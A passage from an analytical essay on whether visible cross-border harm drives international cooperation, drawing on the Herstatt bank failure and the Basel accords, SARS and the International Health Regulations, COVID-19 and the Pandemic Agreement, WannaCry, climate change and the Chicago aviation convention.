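The freeze, which caused the largest part of the damage, was harder to attribute. Even with perfect records of the original debts, no one could have traced it to a single responsible party. A London bank that couldn't get a quotation in Zurich may never have traded with Herstatt. Its trouble began with a fraud in Cologne and a German decision about closing time, but other banks' precautions spread it, and the New York recall rule made it worse. On 16 July the chairman of the London clearing banks complained by telex to the chairman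 of the New York Clearing House and asked him to drop the rule. The Dutch bankers' association made the same request a week later. Both blamed the New York rule for harm that had started in Germany.

Herstatt's failure was public news, but the complaints that reached central banks came from other banks, and most voters had no reason to care which day a dollar payment became final. The failure was therefore at best a weak focusing event in Birkland's sense. Central bankers could act without public pressure because they already met regularly at the BIS and could set up a committee without parliamentary ratification.

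They also had reason to worry about their own banks. Franklin National, a much larger bank on Long Island, had lost heavily on currencies and failed that October. The American authorities kept it going until they could sell its remaining assets to a group of European banks, and no comparable freeze followed. The difference suggests that how a government closes a bank affects how much harm crosses the border, and that a large failure can be less disruptive abroad than a small one. Lloyds lost money through a rogue trader at its Lugano branch, and banks in Belgium, Switzerland and Germany also reported large losses that year.

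This makes Herstatt's influence hard to isolate. Some governors may have wanted a committee because Herstatt's failure had hurt banks in their countries. Others may have feared that one of their own banks would fail next, a motive that doesn't require any harm to cross a border.

### A committee without powers

In early autumn 1974, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a group of leading market economies, discussed an early-warning system for bank failures. At the end of the year they set up what became the Basel Committee. The BIS announced the committee in a press release on 12 February 1975, with George Blunden of the Bank of England as chairman and the modest task of helping the governors with "surveillance and exchange of information." The members first met that month.

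They soon abandoned the early-warning system. Schenk writes in The Conversation that it shrank to an informal sharing of gossip. Supervisors would have had to tell foreigners when one of their own banks was in trouble, and such a warning can start the run it is meant to prevent. Officials had agreed that they needed warnings but were unwilling to give them. The duty to notify in the 1986 nuclear convention was more successful, perhaps because announcing a reactor accident doesn't make the accident worse.

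Members turned instead to who should supervise a bank's operations abroad. Their Concordat of 1975 divided this responsibility between the parent authority, in the country where a bank has its headquarters, and the host authority, in the country where it has a branch or subsidiary. The parent authority, for example, had the main responsibility for supervising a foreign branch's solvency. The BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* says that one aim of this early work was to ensure that no bank escaped supervision and that supervision was adequate everywhere.

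The Concordat addressed a real problem, uncertainty over who should supervise a bank, but that uncertainty hadn't made Herstatt's failure so disruptive. Everyone knew that Germany was responsible for supervising Herstatt. The disruption came from the German authorities acting too late and closing the bank in the middle of its trades. Supervisors had also not agreed in the Concordat on how safe a bank had to be. In a 2013 speech marking the 25th anniversary of the 1988 accord, republished by beSpacific, the speaker called the Concordat "not a standard per se."

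In a 1977 speech that Schenk quotes, Blunden called bank supervision "a jealously guarded national prerogative" and saw no prospect of placing it under an international authority. The committee still revised its principles in 1983, after new failures exposed gaps. In 1992, a year after the collapse of BCCI, a bank with operations in many countries, the committee turned some of the Concordat's principles into minimum standards for supervising international banking groups. This fits the finding by DeLeo and colleagues that policy tends to change after repeated experience of the same problem.

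### Twenty-eight years to close the time gap

Herstatt had shown how a currency trade could go wrong, but according to Schenk the new committee did not take up settlement risk. Commercial banks did not address it either. They were then building SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions, but they limited it to messages. The money still moved through the same accounts, with the same delay between the two sides' payments.

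The first improvement was netting. If one bank owes another $100 million and is owed $90 million in the same currency on the same day, they can settle with a single payment of $10 million, which leaves much less at risk. A 1986 study of 23 banks in London estimated that netting would cut each bank's exposure at settlement by about $350 million a day. Only nine of them joined the trial that summer, partly because of the initial cost.

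Central banks formed a permanent committee on payment systems in 1990 and published minimum standards for netting schemes. They also learned from a survey of 63 internationally active banks that only 11% measured their settlement risk properly at the end of 1993, and only 39% did at the end of 1997. Most of these banks had seen no disaster since 1974. The payment system had survived several bank failures, sometimes with official help, and Schenk thinks this probably made the banks complacent.

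The central bankers' payments committee finally threatened to refer the matter to the Basel Committee, which could have made banks hold more capital against the risk. Two rival private schemes, one mainly European and one mainly American, then merged in 1997 to form CLS Bank. It opened in September 2002 (Galati 2002, *Settlement risk in foreign exchange markets and CLS Bank*) with 39 banks and seven currencies.

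CLS makes each payment in a trade conditional on the other. In the earlier example, Herstatt would receive the New York bank's marks only if the New York bank received Herstatt's dollars in the same step. If Herstatt failed first, the New York bank would keep its marks. It might still lose $200,000 replacing the trade, but it couldn't lose the $10 million.

Many trades still settle outside such systems. The BIS found that in April 2025 banks settled about $1.4 trillion a day, or 10% of the total, without protection against this risk. On a basis comparable with 2006, the unprotected share had fallen from 32% to 15%, mostly because of more netting. Some currencies, same-day trades and smaller institutions remain outside the system.

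This delay is the strongest evidence in the Herstatt case that visible cross-border harm is not sufficient for cooperation. The harm was visible, the cause was simple, and central bankers agreed it was a problem. But the banks that would have to pay for a fix did not feel exposed enough to build one until regulators threatened to make the risk expensive.

### Who wanted the 1988 accord?

The Basel Committee set its first common standards for bank safety in 1988. They covered capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The accord required banks to have capital equal to at least 8% of their assets by the end of 1992, with each asset weighted for risk. The table shows the main weights. "OECD" refers to members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, most of them rich countries.

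| Borrower | Risk weight | Capital needed per $100 lent |
|---|---|---|
| OECD government | 0% | $0 |
| OECD bank | 20% | $1.60 |
| Homebuyer with a mortgage | 50% | $4 |
| Company | 100% | $8 |

A bank that lent $100 to each of these borrowers would need $13.60 of capital for its $400 of loans.

By then Herstatt was fourteen years in the past, and a newer shock had hit the banks when governments in Latin America could no longer service their debts. The nine largest American banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil alone, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*.

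In *Redistributive Cooperation*, Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue that the accord grew out of American domestic politics and shifted income from Japanese banks to American ones. In Oatley's account, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) needed 47% more money to lend to the debtor countries, including $8.4 billion from the United States. Congress agreed to pay but demanded that American banks hold more capital. The banks objected that this would further disadvantage them against Japanese competitors, which had looser rules. So Congress tied the higher requirements to an international agreement.

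Other countries still had to accept the rules. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on common capital rules, which raised the prospect that foreign banks would have to meet them to do business in New York and London. Oatley and Nabors conclude that other countries agreed only after the United States had used its market power to rule out the status quo. In their view, the accord did not make every party better off.

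Kapstein's *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (1989) gave a more cooperative explanation. In its example, two banks each have $100 in assets, but one has $5 of capital and the other has $2.50. If shareholders in both demand the same percentage return, the second bank has to earn only half as much profit, so it can charge its customers less. Governments that want their banks to win business therefore have a reason to keep capital rules loose, even if they would all prefer safer banks. Kapstein credited the accord to market pressures, growing shared knowledge about the risks, and American and British leadership.

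If Japan and the other reluctant governments wanted stricter rules but feared acting alone, they gained from a common rule, as the two countries with identical factories do. If they were content with their existing rules, the United States made them adopt stricter ones they didn't want.

Share prices provide some evidence against the redistribution argument. Wagster's *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained 31.63% from the accord, while the effects on other banks' shareholders were not significant. If Washington meant to take income from Japanese banks, investors apparently didn't expect it to work. This weakens the claim about the accord's effect more than the claim about Washington's motive, since governments can misjudge what their policies will do.

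In its own history, the BIS acknowledges that the committee wanted both to strengthen international banking and to remove a source of competitive inequality. The danger itself did not require a rule about capital. Kobrak and Troege's *From Basel to bailouts* (2015) points out that most European countries had successfully relied since the Second World War on other tools, such as liquidity rules, limits on lending and hands-on supervision. American and British influence is a likely reason the committee chose to concentrate on capital.

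Oatley and Nabors explain persuasively why the United States pushed for an agreement when it did, but their claim that there were no joint gains is weaker. Large banks lend to and trade with one another across borders, and Herstatt had shown that even a small bank's failure could freeze payments in several countries. Japan's trading partners therefore had a safety interest in how much capital Japanese banks held, and Japan had the same interest in the capital of its partners' banks.

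Either way, Herstatt contributed to the accord mainly through the committee created in response to it. By 1987 the committee's members had been meeting three or four times a year for more than a decade. They knew one another's rules and had broadly agreed on weighting assets by risk. That probably made a wider accord easier to draft, but the decisive pressure for one came from the debt crisis and competition with Japanese banks.

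### 2007–08: losses in many countries at once

The next major standards came much faster. In 2007 and 2008, banks in the United States, Britain and continental Europe took heavy losses at about the same time, many on securities backed by American mortgages. Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, failed in September 2008. The Basel Committee agreed on new standards, Basel III, 27 months later, in December 2010.

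Basel III raised the minimum for common equity, the most reliable form of capital, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%. It also required banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, and it limited their total borrowing regardless of how safe their assets appeared. These were costly changes to how banks operated, comparable to the reactor upgrades that members of the nuclear safety convention declined to make binding after Fukushima.

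Major governments acted quickly partly because they had losses at home and did not need to be persuaded by harm to another country. The crisis also does not fit well with a model in which one country harms its neighbors. The mortgages were American, but European banks had bought and repackaged the securities, and their supervisors had let them do it with too little capital.

Another reason is that the forum and much of the expertise already existed. The BIS says the need to strengthen the old rules was apparent even before Lehman failed, and the committee issued new principles on liquidity the month Lehman failed. In 2009 governments turned the Financial Stability Forum, which the BIS says was a response to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, into the Financial Stability Board, a stronger body with more members that coordinates financial regulation. Wilkinson and colleagues include a financial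 crash caused by AI among their possible future crises, and conclude that such responses work best when they can use existing institutions, technical expertise and monitoring.

Those institutions had not prevented the crisis. The forum had met for ten years before it, and the 1988 accord may have added to the danger. The accord required the same capital for a loan to a top-rated company as for one to a struggling start-up, which rewarded banks for choosing the riskier, better-paying borrower. CLS, the fix for Herstatt's problem, held up better. Schenk reports that Citibank cleared Lehman's payments through it with some official support. But Norman found that banks in Britain again began to delay payments in October 2008, in the days before the government rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland.

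Basel standards still depend on each country to implement them. Members have agreed to do so, and the Basel Committee reviews their rules and publishes the results, but it can't impose penalties. It completed the last Basel III reforms in 2017. In 2026, US regulators were still proposing rules to implement them, according to a letter from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an American research group.

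## SARS: exported infections and the duty to report outbreaks

In early 2003, doctors in Hanoi, Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto began treating patients with a severe pneumonia they couldn't identify. Investigators traced all four outbreaks to one floor of a hotel, and from there to Guangdong province in southern China, where the disease had been spreading since November. The World Health Organization (WHO) named it severe acute respiratory syndrome, or SARS. In 2005 the WHO's members adopted new International Health Regulations, which oblige governments to report dangerous outbreaks of any disease, including unknown ones.

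SARS supports the claim about visible harm better than Herstatt does, because the new rules addressed the failure the outbreak exposed. But WHO began revising the old regulations eight years before the outbreak.

### One guest on the ninth floor

The first known SARS patient fell ill in the city of Foshan on 16 November 2002. *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (2004), by the WHO officials Heymann and Rodier, describes a first wave of small, seemingly unrelated clusters across Guangdong. A second wave, which began in early February, spread much more among health workers. On 21 February, a 65-year-old doctor who had treated patients in the province was already ill when he checked into the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong. He infected at least 12 other guests and visitors to the ninth floor, according to WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003).

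One of them, a businessman, flew to Hanoi and entered a hospital there on 26 February. His infection led to 62 cases in northern Vietnam. A former flight attendant went home to Singapore, where investigators later linked her illness to more than 100 other cases. A Hong Kong man who had only visited a friend at the hotel started an outbreak among staff at the Prince of Wales Hospital.

A 78-year-old woman flew home to Toronto and died on 5 March. Her son had already caught SARS, and in the hospital he infected two patients and a health worker, who infected others before anyone recognized the disease. *SARS in Healthcare Facilities, Toronto and Taiwan* reports 128 cases in that hospital outbreak.

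WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) gives a final count of 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths in 29 countries and areas, counting mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan separately. More than half the deaths occurred outside mainland China. About a fifth of the patients were health workers. Twenty of the 29 places recorded only imported cases, which helps explain why WHO could declare the outbreak contained on 5 July 2003.

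The death toll was small for an epidemic, but early estimates put the cost at $30 billion in the Far East alone. WHO considered every country with an international airport to be at risk. Most governments could therefore see themselves as possible victims, and many as possible sources of the next outbreak. This resembles the case of two countries with identical factories, where each has a reason to want a common rule.

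### How investigators found a common source

Contact tracers ask patients where they have been and whom they have met, and look for overlaps. Laboratories test whether patients carry the same microbe. SARS investigators needed both kinds of evidence, because several sick people can stay at the same hotel by coincidence, and finding the same virus in patients doesn't show how it spread.

Singapore told Hong Kong on 8 March that three of its pneumonia patients had stayed at the Metropole, but this was not enough to implicate the hotel. *The role of the hotel industry in the response to emerging epidemics* reports that a crucial link came from the first patient in the Prince of Wales outbreak. Hong Kong officials identified him on 14 March, but he mentioned visiting the hotel only on 19 March, after several rounds of questions. The same day, the government announced that seven patients had stayed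 on or visited the same floor. About a week later, *Outbreak of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, matched individual hotel patients to the outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore, Toronto and two Hong Kong hospitals.

Laboratory scientists first suspected a new influenza, partly because Hong Kong had just confirmed two cases of bird flu, but they ruled it out. On 17 March WHO linked 11 laboratories through a shared website and daily conference calls. The CDC announced on 24 March that it had found a previously unknown coronavirus, although some patients also carried a different virus. The laboratories confirmed the coronavirus as the cause in mid-April.

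The connection to Guangdong still had to be established. On 26 March a WHO team in China reviewed how doctors there had defined their cases and concluded that most were probably SARS. Later genetic analysis showed that viruses from Guangzhou, the provincial capital, shared an origin with those found abroad.

Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, raised the alarm on 28 February, and it took about four more weeks to trace the disease to Guangdong. This was much slower than tracing Chernobyl's fallout and much faster than settling the cause of the damage at Trail. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and an emergency travel advisory on 15 March, before anyone had traced the disease to Guangdong, established the hotel link or identified the virus. Isolating patients and tracing their contacts would work without that knowledge.

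### What reached WHO before the official report

Besides governments, WHO got information from the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a Canadian computer system that searched more than 950 news feeds and online discussion groups for signs of disease. According to the Government of Canada's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network*, the idea dates from 1994, when television reports revealed an outbreak of plague in Surat, India. Software and human reviewers sorted some 18,000 items a day, of which about 200 merited further analysis by WHO. In 2003 WHO credited GPHIN with the first hints of about 40% of the outbreaks it investigated. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* gives a higher share, 56% of 578 outbreaks between 1998 and 2001.

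The same article overstates GPHIN's success when it credits the system with detecting the Guangdong outbreak on 27 November 2002. Heymann and Rodier explain that the November reports concerned influenza. WHO asked China about them on 5 and 11 December and received a detailed answer on 12 December. Tests of 23 influenza samples had found type B strains in all but one, and the number of cases was normal for the season. Influenza and SARS were probably circulating in Guangdong at the same time, so the answer may have been accurate but missed the new disease.

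News scanning also depends on what newspapers can print. In January, local papers reported that people were buying up medicines because of rumors of an epidemic. *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak*, by the CECC, a US government commission on China, reports that the papers then gave most of their coverage to official denials. This weakens GPHIN as an outside observer in step 2, because although Canada controlled the software, the Chinese government controlled much of the news it could scan. The government did not control hospitals in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto.

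On 10 February, WHO's Beijing office received an email about a disease in Guangdong that had reportedly killed more than 100 people. The sender was the son of a former WHO employee, according to Fidler (2004) in *China Confronts Public Health's 'New World Order'*. The same day, ProMED, an email network for outbreak reports, asked its readers about rumors of deaths and closed hospitals, and WHO approached the Chinese government. On 11 February, the health ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths.

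The email exaggerated the deaths, but the official figures were also wrong. In late March China raised the Guangdong totals to 792 cases and 31 deaths. On 9 April a prominent Chinese doctor publicly accused the government of hiding cases in Beijing. A week later a WHO team estimated that the city might have 200 cases, when the official count was 37. On 20 April the authorities disclosed 339 more.

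Fidler, a specialist in international health law, argues that information from outside government forced China into each of these retreats. The sequence of events supports this, but the retreats took more than two months, during which SARS spread to most of the countries it eventually reached. Emails and rumors led China to admit the outbreak to WHO in February, but full disclosure came only after outbreaks abroad had given other governments a strong reason to demand it.

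### A legal duty covering three diseases

The regulations in force in 2003 required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Fidler concludes that China broke no international rule by keeping quiet about SARS. He considers whether the no-harm rule could fill the gap and finds two obstacles. States pollute one another's territory so routinely that their conduct hardly supports a general customary duty. Even if such a duty covered disease, nobody had settled what would breach it or whether a breach required negligence. The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion weakens the first obstacle, at least for environmental harm, but does less to resolve the second.

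A longer list would not have been enough, because governments often failed to report even the three listed diseases. WHO's member states had asked for a revision in May 1995, after the plague outbreak in India and a cholera epidemic in Latin America. WHO first proposed replacing named diseases with syndromes, sets of symptoms that doctors could report before a laboratory had identified the cause. It tested this approach in 22 countries and decided it didn't suit international rules.

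A draft of the revised regulations, released in February 1998, failed to win wide support. According to the American Society of International Law's *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*, other disputes then overshadowed the project, including one over drug patents and access to AIDS treatment. In May 2003, during the SARS outbreak, health ministers called for better surveillance and endorsed WHO's use of unofficial sources. The new regulations they adopted in May 2005 took effect in June 2007.

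ASIL says SARS "accelerated" the revision, which fits the record better than saying SARS caused it. Before the outbreak, WHO was already trying to move beyond a fixed list of diseases, and its members had approved the use of unofficial information in 2001. But eight years of work had not produced an agreed text, and governments agreed on one two years after SARS. The outbreak probably affected the timing more than the basic design. It is harder to say whether governments would have accepted such intrusive rules without SARS, since another frightening outbreak, perhaps of bird flu, might have had the same effect.

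As with the nuclear conventions, the crisis built political support for ideas that specialists had already developed. The health regulations took longer to negotiate than the nuclear conventions, but they also require more. Each country must build the capacity to detect, assess and respond to outbreaks, from local clinics to the national government. The regulations therefore set standards as well as a duty to report outbreaks.

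### How Annex 2 works

Annex 2 of the regulations tells a government which events to report. A single case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS always requires notice to WHO. For other potentially dangerous events, the government asks four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
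4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A government that answers yes to at least two of the four questions must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. The three diseases in the old regulations no longer require automatic notification. A government must always apply the four questions to cholera, yellow fever and pneumonic plague, but it may not have to report a single ordinary case.

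SARS is now on the automatic list, so the useful test is to apply the questions to the disease when it was still unknown. WHO's notice of 14 February 2003, *Acute respiratory syndrome*, and its later chronology record what China had officially disclosed by then.

| Question | Answer in early February 2003 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Yes | 305 cases and five deaths, with about 30% of cases among health workers |
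| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Pneumonia of unknown cause in six municipalities |
| Risk of international spread? | Probably | An infectious disease in a province bordering Hong Kong, but no known case abroad |
| Risk of restrictions? | Uncertain | Likely if the disease spread, but no country had yet imposed any |

The second and third answers would have been enough even if a reluctant official had disputed the first because fewer than 2% of reported patients had died. Annex 2 would therefore have required notice about two weeks before the sick doctor reached Hong Kong, or earlier if officials had assessed the outbreak in January.

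The regulations' deadlines for national governments may not have made China notify WHO any sooner. *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* dates Guangdong's report to the central government to 8 February. The regulations expect national authorities to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and then give them 24 hours to notify WHO. If Beijing first learned of the outbreak on 8 February, it could have used all of that time and still notified WHO on 11 February, the day it actually did.

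Most of the delay occurred within Guangdong, and not all of it was deliberate. According to *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, provincial investigators either did not recognize the outbreak's global implications or failed to report them, and early laboratory work focused on the wrong organism. The regulations require local health services to report upward immediately, but WHO has to rely on the national government to enforce this.

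The new rules would have made a bigger difference after 11 February. A government that has notified WHO must keep sending timely and accurate information, including numbers of cases and deaths, so China's undercounting in February and March would have been a breach. Other countries, the outside observers in step 2, must also tell WHO within 24 hours when they learn of imported or exported cases that could spread the disease.

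The regulations also let WHO act on unofficial reports. It must first ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate, WHO can share what it knows with other countries. After consulting a committee of experts, WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency even if the affected country objects.

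Governments amended the rules in 2024, after COVID-19. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the changes. Annex 2 of the rules now specifically mentions "clusters of cases of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause," which describes Guangdong in early 2003 almost exactly. If a government refuses help and the risk is large enough, WHO now "should" share its information, rather than "may". According to *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Updated* (2026), by the health nonprofit Resolve to Save Lives, the regulations bind every WHO member that does not opt out.

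### Why a government may still delay

Under the fourth question in Annex 2, a serious risk of trade or travel restrictions counts as a reason to report an outbreak. The system's main weakness is that this risk is also the government's strongest reason not to report it. Fidler finds that countries have often hidden or played down outbreaks because they feared economic losses and damage to their reputation. Those fears were reasonable, since according to ASIL, WHO members frequently impose "excessive and irrational" restrictions on countries with outbreaks.

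Suppose that reporting an outbreak would cost a country $100 million in lost trade and tourism. If the government hides the outbreak and is found out, the country loses $150 million, because lost trust and a larger outbreak at home add $50 million. If the outbreak fades unnoticed, the country loses almost nothing. Hiding the outbreak therefore has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of discovery is below two-thirds. At a 50% chance, the expected cost of hiding it is $75 million. As in the factory example, the government's calculation leaves out the harm to other countries.

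News scanning makes outbreaks more likely to be discovered. Fidler argues that governments lose their incentive to hide outbreaks once exposure is certain to be quick and embarrassing. The SARS cover-up only partly supports this. It failed and did China great damage, but it lasted for months, and the authorities could still have hoped that the disease would die out before they were exposed. CECC found that China's reforms after SARS increased the flow of information to the central government but not to the public. In May 2003 officials were threatening to prosecute internet users for spreading rumors about the disease, and such threats make outbreaks harder for outsiders to discover.

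The other approach is to reduce the cost of honest reporting. If restrictions cost the country only $40 million and the extra penalty for concealment stayed the same, hiding the outbreak would be less expensive than reporting it only when the chance of discovery was below 44%. The regulations are meant to reduce this cost by requiring countries to justify restrictions that go beyond WHO's advice. WHO can ask a country to reconsider them but can't make it lift them. WHO also generally keeps a government's notifications from other countries until certain conditions are met, such as the declaration of an international emergency. This gives the government some time before restrictions begin, but leaves its neighbors uninformed.

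WHO's own travel advice can also harm the places it covers. Canada reported its first Toronto cases on 14 March 2003, the day its health authorities alerted local hospitals. On 23 April WHO advised travelers to postpone all but essential trips to Toronto. The same announcement covered Beijing, where the authorities had just admitted to hundreds of undisclosed cases. WHO had sound medical reasons for including Toronto, because investigators could no longer link every new case there to a known chain of infection. It lifted the Toronto advice a week later.

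## Visible harm without agreement, and agreement without visible harm

Governments eventually reached some agreement after Chernobyl, Herstatt and SARS, so those cases can't show whether visible harm is sufficient or necessary for cooperation. COVID-19, the WannaCry computer attack and climate change are better tests of whether it is sufficient, because the harm crossed borders and the rules were late or weak. The agreements on aviation and the ozone layer are the best tests of whether it is necessary.

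### COVID-19: far more deaths than SARS

SARS killed 774 people, and new health regulations followed within two years. For COVID-19, WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, meaning deaths beyond those expected from earlier trends. Countries reported only 7.0 million deaths from the disease. Some of the gap comes from missed cases and some from disrupted health care. If more visible harm reliably produced stronger rules, the rules after COVID-19 should have been much stronger than those after SARS.

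It was clear within weeks that the first known outbreak of COVID-19 was in Wuhan, in central China, but how the virus first infected people is still disputed. In a report published by WHO (2025) in June, a panel of 27 experts concluded that the evidence leans toward a spillover from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak. WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety at the city's laboratories, but China had not provided them. The panel also lacked access to key American and German intelligence reports, according to Health Policy Watch's *Animal source most likely origin of SARS-CoV2*. The US government treats the matter as settled, and the White House describes a leak as the "true origins" of the disease in the full title of *Lab Leak* (2025).

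Rules on prevention depend on knowing the cause, as they did for reactor design after Chernobyl. The obvious preventive rules would cover the wildlife trade if the virus came from a market, and laboratory safety if it came from a laboratory. Governments that disagree about its origin will struggle to agree on prevention.

The disputed origin can't explain the poor cooperation on vaccines, though, because where the virus came from doesn't affect how to share them fairly. Rich countries bought up most of the early supply. COVAX, the international sharing scheme, aimed to deliver about two billion doses by the end of 2021 but didn't reach its first billion until January 2022. Wilkinson and colleagues blame vaccine nationalism and geopolitical recriminations, which prevailed even though every country had an interest in controlling the pandemic.

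Facing the same disease gave governments a real reason to cooperate, but it also made them compete for the same supplies. While vaccines were scarce, each dose used in one country was unavailable to another, and voters judged their governments by deaths at home.

### An agreement that nobody can sign yet

Wilkinson and colleagues are somewhat too harsh in concluding that the pandemic produced little or no durable international architecture. WHO's members amended the health regulations by consensus in 2024, and the amendments took effect in September 2025 for the countries that had accepted them. Besides the reporting changes described in the previous section, the amendments created a "pandemic emergency" category for the most serious crises (ASCP, *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules*, 2025).

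The United States formally rejected the amendments in July 2025. Its health department (HHS) said they would let WHO order global lockdowns. Experts quoted in *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) called that claim "entirely untrue."

The larger project was a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members decided to negotiate in December 2021 and adopted in May 2025. It isn't in force, and no country can sign it yet because governments left the hardest subject, how to share pathogens and the products made from them, to an annex. According to WHO, the agreement opens for signature only after the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, adopts that annex, and it takes effect 30 days after 60 countries have ratified it.

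The Assembly asked in its resolution ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025) for a finished annex by its 79th session, in May 2026. Negotiators missed that date.

WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. According to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on pathogen access and benefit sharing after two weeks of talks in November 2026.

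The annex is meant to set the terms of a trade in which countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccine production available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. But a country hands over its samples at the start of an outbreak, and the vaccines arrive months later, when every government wants them.

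Many poorer countries therefore want firm guarantees. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a proposal from the African countries to keep samples and data in national or regional hands. A manufacturer would have to accept a data access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using the samples or data. One objection is that companies may be able to get the genetic sequences elsewhere. Pakistan's delegate replied that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

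The dispute over sharing virus samples and vaccines began before COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO's members agreed on a framework for sharing both in 2011, but it covers only influenza.

The United States won't be part of the final bargain unless it changes course. It left WHO on 22 January 2026, and HHS's *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* cites the organization's handling of COVID-19 as one reason. American payments to WHO, which had averaged about $680 million a year, have stopped. Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics in October 2026 by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Israel and Argentina opposed.

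A disaster can damage the body that would have to write the new rules. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Western governments were angry at the Soviet Union and took their complaint to the IAEA. After COVID-19, the American government was angry at WHO as well as China, so it left WHO.

### WannaCry: a known culprit and little new law

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. That evening a security researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address he had found in the code. The program tried to contact this address before doing anything else, and shut down if it received a response. Wilkinson and colleagues put the cost to Britain's National Health Service at £92 million and cite an estimate of about $8 billion worldwide.

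Outsiders detected the attack immediately because the ransom demand appeared on their own screens. Tracing it took longer. The American government publicly blamed North Korea that December, and Britain agreed. The program exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, using a tool that had reportedly leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organizations, including British hospitals, hadn't installed it. A government could therefore blame North Korea, the United States or its own hospital managers.

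Wilkinson and colleagues say WannaCry led to little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or mechanisms ready. They also say the attack clarified that hospitals and other critical infrastructure are off-limits to state hackers, but this seems to overstate its effect. By their own account, a UN expert group had developed the relevant norms, which are voluntary, by 2015, two years before the attack. In June 2017, a month after WannaCry, the next UN expert group failed to agree on a report, largely because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations.

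So a forum existed, although it had no power to investigate or punish. A bigger obstacle was probably that several of the exposed states run cyber operations themselves. A binding ban would have protected their hospitals but also restricted their intelligence agencies. North Korea, already under heavy sanctions, had little to lose from further condemnation. The United States charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 and the European Union imposed sanctions in 2020, but these measures did not set a common standard for anyone else.

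### Climate change: why many sources make agreement harder

Governments adopted a framework treaty on climate change in 1992, when most of the damage was still a forecast. They have met almost every year since 1995. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now well over 50% higher than in 1990. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each member to submit a plan for its emissions, but doesn't legally require members to meet their targets.

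Extending the factory example shows why a global problem is harder to solve than one between two neighbors. Suppose 100 countries each have a factory that does $120 million of damage a year, spread evenly, so that each factory costs every country $1.2 million. A filter still costs $50 million. If every country installs one, each pays $50 million and avoids $120 million of damage, for a net gain of $70 million, the same as with two identical factories. But a country that refuses while the others comply saves $50 million and suffers only $1.2 million of extra damage, so it comes out $48.8 million ahead. With two factories, it came out only $20 million ahead. Each of the other countries loses just $1.2 million from the refusal, so none has much reason to contest it.

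Attribution is also harder. Scientists know that greenhouse gases cause the warming, and they can estimate how much it raised the odds of a particular heat wave. They can't trace the heat wave to a particular power plant, because carbon dioxide from every country mixes in the atmosphere. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the weak commitments so far on contested attribution, divergent interests and resistance to expensive measures. In the example, everyone knows exactly what each factory does, which suggests that divergent interests and resistance to expensive measures would cause trouble even if attribution were perfect.

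### Aviation standards without a disaster

Delegates from 52 countries met in Chicago in November 1944 to plan postwar civil aviation. The war had produced long-range aircraft and a network of airfields, and governments expected airlines to use them as soon as the fighting stopped. That expectation, rather than a foreign air disaster, prompted the conference. On 7 December the delegates adopted the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

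ICAO adopts technical standards on matters such as pilot licensing, airworthiness and air traffic control. A country that can't or won't follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own practice differs. The convention also gives countries a reason to comply. Members must recognize each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licenses, but only if the issuing country meets the minimum standards, so a government with lax rules risks having other countries turn its airlines away.

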